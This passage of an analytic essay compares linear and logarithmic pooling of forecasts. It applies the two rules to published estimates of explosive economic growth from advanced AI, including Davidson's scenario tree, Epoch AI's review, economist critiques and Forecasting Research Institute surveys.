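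Kascha and Ravazzolo also proved that, with fixed weights, neither pool can have a worse expected log score than the worst model in it. They call this insurance against picking a bad model, but it can offer little protection for growth forecasts. Suppose the explosive model gives explosive growth a probability of 80 percent, the saturating model gives it one in a million, and it happens. With equal weights, the log scores (lower is better) are 13.8 for the saturating model, 6.2 for the logarithmic pool and 0.9 for the linear pool. Both pools do better than the worst model, but the logarithmic pool still gives explosive growth a probability of only 0.2 percent.

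### Pooled forecasts from AI models

Recent tests combine forecasts from large language models, which can answer thousands of questions cheaply. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two weaker AI forecasters could together match the strongest one in their group. The study covered 70 forecasters in 16 groups, each of which had answered more than 1,000 of the same questions from ForecastBench, a running collection used to score AI and human forecasters.

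They combined each pair by averaging either probabilities or log-odds, with weights learned from separate training questions. Under the linear rule, at least one weaker pair matched or beat the strongest forecaster in 11 of the 16 groups, and at least one came within 5 percent of its Brier score in all 16. But each group had about 70 pairs, and it is easier to find one good pair among 70 than to pick it in advance. The experiment shows that linear pooling can work well for AI forecasters, but it tested weak models against strong ones and does not rank the two rules. Whether a weaker pair won could depend on which rule combined it.

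Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Igor Douven, who pooled forecasts from fifteen language models. Rules that learned from past data how to combine the models did better than the classical pools or any single model. Much of the gain came from questions where the models disagreed. As with inflation, learning how much to trust each source seems to matter more than choosing between the two averages, provided there are enough past questions to learn from.

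### Why these tests never met a veto

The code for the Metaculus comparison uses probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, so the comparison cannot measure how often forecasters who give probabilities far below 1 percent are right. Suppose 77 of 78 forecasters say 50 percent and one says 1 percent. The linear pool is 49.4 percent and the logarithmic pool is 48.5 percent. If the last forecaster could say 10⁻¹⁴² instead, the linear pool would still be 49.4 percent, but the logarithmic pool would be 1.5 percent.

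The missing cases could easily change the ranking. Over the 847 questions, the logarithmic pool's total advantage in log score with equal weights was about 25 points. In the 80 percent example, it scores 5.3 points worse than the linear pool if explosive growth happens after the saturating model gave it a probability of one in a million. Five such misses would cancel the advantage. If the saturating model had given a probability of 10⁻¹⁴², a single miss would put the logarithmic pool about 162 points behind, more than six times its total advantage.

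The Brier score penalizes a near-zero forecast barely more than a low one, because its penalty for a single forecast is at most 1. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.2 percent scores 0.996 and a forecast of 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ scores 1. Satopää and colleagues' comparison of the rules and Peng and colleagues' main result both rest on this score, so they are a weak guide to how damaging a veto can be.

The inflation models could in principle have given some outcomes near-zero probability, because their forecasts were all bell curves. But those forecasts were mostly similar. For the United States one quarter ahead, the typical error of the worst model was only 18 percent larger than that of the best. All of them were linear models with similar inputs, and the test period ended before the financial crisis of autumn 2008. None of them predicted that inflation was about to behave as it never had before,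 which is what the explosive model predicts for growth.

The other tests have the same limitation. Their questions resolved within a few years, and many were of a familiar kind, with a record of how often the answer is "yes". A permanent tenfold rise in the world economy's growth rate would be a new kind of event, at least for anyone alive today. The tests therefore give little reason to think that the rule that does best on ordinary questions would also do best on this one, though it might.

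### When the logarithmic pool would have the better score

With equal weights on 80 percent and one in a million, the logarithmic pool has the better expected log score only if the true chance of explosive growth is below about 9 percent, as noted earlier. That line comes from these scores:

| | Explosive growth happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (40%) | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic pool (0.2%) | 6.22 | 0.002 |

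Let t be the true chance, meaning the probability that someone with all the relevant evidence would give. The logarithmic pool loses 5.30 with probability t and gains 0.51 otherwise, so it comes out ahead if

5.30 × t < 0.51 × (1 − t)

which is true when t is below 0.51 / (0.51 + 5.30), or about 9 percent. Under the Brier score, the better forecast is simply the one closer to t, so the dividing line is halfway between the two pools, at about 20 percent. If the true chance were 15 percent, the two scores would pick different winners.

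The dividing line also moves with the saturating model's forecast.

| Saturating model's probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Dividing line, log score | Dividing line, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.5% | 16.7% | 28% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 40.05% | 6.0% | 19% | 23% |
| One in a million | 40% | 0.2% | 9% | 20% |
| 10⁻¹⁴² | 40% | 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 0.3% | 20% |

A forecast can have a better expected score than another and still be far from the true chance. In the last row, the logarithmic pool has the better expected log score whenever the true chance is below 0.3 percent, a threshold some 68 orders of magnitude above the pool's own figure. Near that threshold, it scores better only because the linear pool's 40 percent is also far off. In the one-in-a-million case, if the true chance were 5 percent, the expected log score would be 0.31 for the logarithmic pool and 0.53 for the linear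 pool, but a forecast of 5 percent would do better than both, at 0.20.

To use the 9 percent line, a forecaster has to know whether the chance of explosive growth is above or below it, which is what the pool was supposed to estimate. A forecaster who already accepts one rule's result, whether 40 percent or 0.2 percent, will therefore judge that rule to be the better one.

Waiting for the outcome would also give little evidence about which forecast is better. No explosive growth by 2100 would be only 1.7 times as likely under a forecast of 0.2 percent as under one of 40 percent. Six independent questions of this kind would all have to resolve "no" to favour the lower forecast by about 20 to 1.

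A more useful test would collect past disputes in which one serious model gave an event a high probability and another nearly ruled it out, and count how often the event happened. It would be hard to collect these cases without picking famous surprises, like the radioactivity that overturned Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, and leaving out forgotten bold predictions. If it were done well, the frequency would estimate the chance that the bolder model is right, and a forecaster could use it as that model's weight in the linear pool instead of the 50 percent assumed here.

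## Published growth forecasts combined under each rule

Davidson calculates the chance of explosive growth by 2100 in two ways. In the shorter one, he multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth then follows, which gives more than 10 percent.

The first bound is cautious. In a blog post about the report, Davidson mentions two estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2100. Cotra's is about 80 percent, and his own, based on analogies with earlier technologies, is about 20 percent. With equal weights, both pools give 50 percent, because the average of 80 and 20 is 50 and the geometric mean of the odds, 4 and 1/4, is 1.

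### Davidson's scenario tree

The longer version, in an appendix, gives a probability of about 30 percent. It starts with the chance that by 2080 someone will have built a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely. Davidson picked 2080 because growth might then take a few decades to reach 30 percent a year.

He draws on three sources for this chance. Surveys of AI researchers suggest about 45 percent, and his own earlier study suggests 15 percent. The best guess in Cotra's study is 70 percent, but he leans towards the study's low end and uses 50 percent. He gives Cotra's study a weight of 0.7 and the other two about 0.15 each. The weighted average is 44 percent, and he settles on 45. Averaging the log-odds would have given 43 percent, so the choice of rule hardly matters at this step.

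Next he estimates the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth. He gives 80 percent to theories in which new ideas drive growth, raises this to 90 because some other theories also imply explosive growth, and cuts it back to 80 in case none of these theories holds once machines can replace people entirely. He then allows a 25 percent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, although he says he did very little research on this. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives 60 percent. He would have said about 75 percent if he had picked the figure directly.

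| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance of explosive growth in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual worker by 2080 | 45% | 60% | 27 points |
| No virtual worker by 2080 | 55% | 2% | 1.1 points |
| Total | 100% | | 28.1% |

Davidson rounds the total to 30 percent. The 2 percent covers causes other than advanced AI, such as computer emulations of human brains. He thinks 5 to 10 percent would also be reasonable for these causes.

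Davidson's calculation is a linear pool that weights the chance of explosive growth in each scenario by the probability of that scenario. Averaging the log-odds of his 60 percent with advanced AI and 2 percent without it, using the same weights, would give 12.4 percent. If he had put the chance without advanced AI at one in a million, his total would have fallen only to 27 percent, while the logarithmic average would have fallen to 0.06 percent. Such a large drop would make no sense here, because a tiny chance of explosive growth in one scenario is not evidence about the chance in the other.

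Davidson's tree also gives about 8 percent to a lasting rise in growth to between 5 and 30 percent a year, 25 percent to growth near its recent rate, and 40 percent to slower growth, which he therefore considers more likely than explosive growth. He says that on a different day he might have put the chance of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60, and he is confident only that it is above 10.

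### Epoch's estimate and the reviewers' reactions

In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which introduces the review, describes the question as whether growth could reach about ten times the rates common in today's richest economies once advanced AI is widely used. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at roughly 50 percent by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

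Because of that condition, Epoch's 50 percent is comparable to Davidson's 60 percent rather than his 30 percent. Writers sometimes describe the 30 percent as his forecast for a world that already has advanced AI, but it is half his forecast for that case. Replacing the 60 percent in his tree with Epoch's 50 percent gives a total of about 24 percent.

Several economists reviewed Davidson's report, and some of them thought his probability was much too high. Ben Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, declined to give a number but called 30 percent growth "very unlikely". (He is not the Charles Jones who introduced the research equation discussed earlier.)

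He objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent instead of 0.3, it has since risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300 percent growth plausible. Growth rose by about 3 percentage points in either case, so in his view history shows only that a rise of that size is possible. He also pointed out that 30 percent growth would multiply income per head by about 700 in 25 years, whereas American income today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve.

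Jones's other main argument was about bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent, because food became cheap. He added that self-driving cars could replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone to their destination faster.

Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument about percentage points to dismiss 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. This is a fair answer to anyone who rules out 30 percent growth on that ground alone, but it doesn't make such growth likely. He also suggested a way to reach 30 percent growth with little new infrastructure. If AI let everyone consume what people who spend $1 million a year consume now, world income per head would rise about a hundredfold. Over 18 years, that would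 be growth of about 30 percent a year. Another reviewer had doubts about this kind of comparison, since the very rich tend to buy services and handmade goods that take a lot of labour.

Assuming that AI could do every human task, that reviewer also gave a probability of about 20 percent to explosive growth in productivity but about zero to explosive growth in output, partly because richer people would choose to work less. A literal zero would make the logarithmic pool zero despite Davidson's 60 percent. If "about zero" meant 1 percent, the equally weighted logarithmic pool would be 11 percent, and if it meant one in a million, the pool would be 0.12 percent. The linear pool is 30 percent or slightly more in each case. The reviewer wrote "about zero" in passing and probably had no exact number in mind, so anyone computing the logarithmic pool would have to choose one.

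Jones's "very unlikely" creates a milder version of the same problem. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of Jones's forecast and Davidson's 30 percent is 6.2 percent if "very unlikely" means 1 percent, and 2 percent if it means 0.1 percent. The linear pool is about 15 percent in either case.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Anton Korinek recommended putting some weight on extrapolating steady growth, some on extrapolating accelerating growth, and significant weight on neither pattern continuing. He did not give the weights, but this mixture is a linear pool with a third component for the possibility that both models are wrong.

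### Surveys and scenarios from 2025 and 2026

The most recent large survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from October 2025 to February 2026, covered 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast average growth in the United States over five-year periods, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress in AI by 2030. The table shows the results for 2045–2049.

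| Group | Median growth forecast | Median, assuming rapid AI progress | Chance of growth above 10% | Chance above 10%, assuming rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

The institute used a different method for each half of the table. For its main results, it took the median of the respondents' answers at each percentile. For the chances of growth above 10 percent, it fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which is a linear pool. The averaged curves are wider than the distributions built from medians. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists' 90th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 is 7.0 percent using medians and 8.4 percent using the averaged curves.

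The difference matters most for extreme outcomes, because a median ignores how far a minority departs from the middle. Suppose 5 of 69 economists gave explosive growth a 60 percent chance and the other 64 gave it 0.1 percent. The median would be 0.1 percent and the average probability would be 4.4 percent. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability would give 0.17 percent. The median also doesn't help choose between the pools, because the middle forecaster is the same whether forecasts are ranked by probability or log-odds.

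Even the averaged curves cannot give a probability of 30 percent growth, because the institute capped them at 10 percent to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the spread. Some of the experts had forecast growth well above that. The figures also stop at 2049. They show that the economists' small chance of very fast growth comes mostly from AI. The economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, and very fast growth a 5.0 percent chance if that progress occurs. Together these account for 0.7 points of their overall 0.9 percent chance of very fast growth.

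In their written survey answers, economists doubted faster growth because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and because power plants and data centres take years to build. Several added that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

The institute also found that the forecasters disagreed less about how fast AI will advance than about what very capable AI would do to the economy. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, that published forecasts differ mainly because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and most economists don't. They add that the low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4.

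In Davidson's tree, doubling the chance of a virtual worker from 45 to 90 percent raises the total chance of explosive growth from 28 to 54 percent. Keeping the 45 percent but cutting the chance that such a worker leads to explosive growth from 60 to 5 percent lowers the total to about 3 percent. The 5 percent is the economists' figure for growth above 10 percent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that evidence about AI's progress alone would not make the two sides agree.

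Forecasts of that progress have changed a great deal since Davidson wrote. In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for the first "general AI system" was 2062, and by April 2026 it was 2032, according to O'Neill and colleagues. A forecaster who accepted the 2032 date would put Davidson's 45 percent much higher. But that date is for the technology's arrival, and does not determine how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

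They also compare five published scenarios for world income per head up to 2050, labelled intelligence explosion, baseline AGI, widespread adoption, modest growth and human extinction. Other recent projections are near the low end. The Forecasting Research Institute cites one from 2025 in which AI raises the level of American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

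None of these scenarios has a probability, so neither rule can combine them until someone assigns them. Davidson's tree has no branch for the extinction scenario and is best read as assuming that civilisation doesn't collapse. A forecaster who gave such a collapse a 10 percent chance would reduce Davidson's 28 percent to about 25 percent.

### Which forecasts describe the same event?

A pool makes sense only if its inputs are probabilities of the same event. Most of the published figures are not.

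| Forecast | What it covers | Region and period | How the answers were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's tree | More than ten years of growth in output per head above 30% | World, beginning before 2100 | Weighted average over scenarios |
| Epoch AI's review | Growth about ten times today's frontier rates | By 2100, given AI that can replace human labour | The two reviewers' own judgement |
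| Christensen and colleagues' survey | Average growth in output per head | World, 2010–2100 | Average of each percentile |
| Forecasting Research Institute, main results | Average growth over five years | United States, to 2049 | Median of each percentile |
| Forecasting Research Institute, averaged curves | Chance of growth above 10% | United States, to 2049 | Linear pool |
| Metaculus, cited by O'Neill and colleagues | Date of the first general AI system | No region | Median |

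None of these forecasters averages log-odds, so the logarithmic figures in the next table are new calculations that they did not publish and might not endorse.

Gross world product counts what people consume and invest in. Korinek argues that an economy of AI systems could double every year while using up energy that people also want, yet measured output might hardly grow. He regards this as one of his central scenarios. Someone who expects AI to transform the world could therefore give explosive growth a low probability.

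### The pooled figures

Three of the forecasts can be expressed as probabilities of Davidson's event, a period of more than ten years, beginning before 2100, in which world output per head grows by over 30 percent a year. Davidson himself gives it a probability of 30 percent. Roodman's model implies at least 90 percent, because growth in the model keeps rising once growth in total output has passed the threshold. Growth in total output differs from growth in output per head only by population growth, which is small by comparison.

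The curve from the economists' survey gives a probability of about 0.6 percent, as calculated earlier, to average growth as high as ten explosive years would produce. This probably overstates the chance of explosive growth, because steady growth of about 5 percent would produce the same average. But the figure leaves out explosions that begin in the 2090s, since most of their fast years would fall after the survey's period ends.

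The corrected rows use the earlier allowance for model error, a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong and a 30 percent chance of explosive growth if it is. This raises the 0.6 percent probability of explosive growth to 3.5 percent.

| Explosive forecast | Saturating forecast | Linear, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights | Linear, 20% on explosive forecast | Logarithmic, 20% on explosive forecast |
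|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model, 90% | Survey curve, 0.6% | 45.3% | 18.9% | 18.5% | 2.5% |
| Roodman's model, 90% | Survey curve corrected for model error, 3.5% | 46.8% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 9.9% |
| Davidson's judgement, 30% | Survey curve, 0.6% | 15.3% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Davidson's judgement, 30% | Survey curve corrected for model error, 3.5% | 16.8% | 11.1% | 8.8% | 5.6% |

The survey curve lowers the logarithmic pool far less when both forecasts refer to the same event. With equal weights, the pool is then 18.9 percent. It would be 5 × 10⁻⁷¹ if Roodman's 90 percent were combined with the survey curve's 3 × 10⁻¹⁴², which refers to ninety years of 30 percent growth.

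The two rules still disagree, especially when most of the weight is on the saturating forecast. In the first row, with 20 percent of the weight on Roodman's model, the linear pool is about seven times the logarithmic one. Correcting the saturating forecast reduces the ratio to about two.

Davidson's 30 percent already allows for ordinary or slower growth, so the third row counts that possibility twice by averaging his figure with the uncorrected survey curve. The fourth row is a better comparison because it pairs his figure with another overall judgement. Roodman's 90 percent is conditional on his equation being right, so it belongs with the uncorrected curve, as in the first row.

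The fourth row also depends on the assumed chance of explosive growth if the saturating model is wrong. Lowering that chance from 30 to 3 percent would reduce the corrected forecast to about 0.8 percent. The equally weighted logarithmic pool would fall from 11.1 to 5.7 percent, and the linear pool from 16.8 to 15.4 percent.

### What a planner could do with these figures

The published forecasts do not cover what a government should do if the chance of 30 percent growth is 5, 15 or 45 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about policy, but it compared a rapid-AI scenario with respondents' ordinary expectations rather than comparing different chances of such growth.

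The case for some of the policies it covered does not depend on explosive growth. Economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 58.3 percent in 2050, or to 55 percent if AI progressed rapidly. About 72 percent of them supported a worker retraining programme, which they thought would raise the share by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. They forecast growth of only 3.5 percent in that scenario, so a labour ministry persuaded by their answers could fund retraining without settling whether the chance of explosive growth is 5 or 45 percent.

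The choice of rule matters more to an organisation like Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss transformative AI. Every figure in the table, including the 1.4 percent, is too high to support dismissing it, though 5 × 10⁻⁷¹ would have been low enough.

For a planner who would prepare only if the chance of explosive growth were at least 10 percent, the choice of pooling rule changes the decision in three of the table's eight comparisons. With equal weights on Davidson's judgement and the uncorrected survey curve, the linear pool is 15.3 percent and the logarithmic pool is 4.8 percent. In the other two, which give Roodman's model a weight of 20 percent, the linear pools are 18.5 and 20.8 percent and the logarithmic pools are 2.5 and 9.9 percent.
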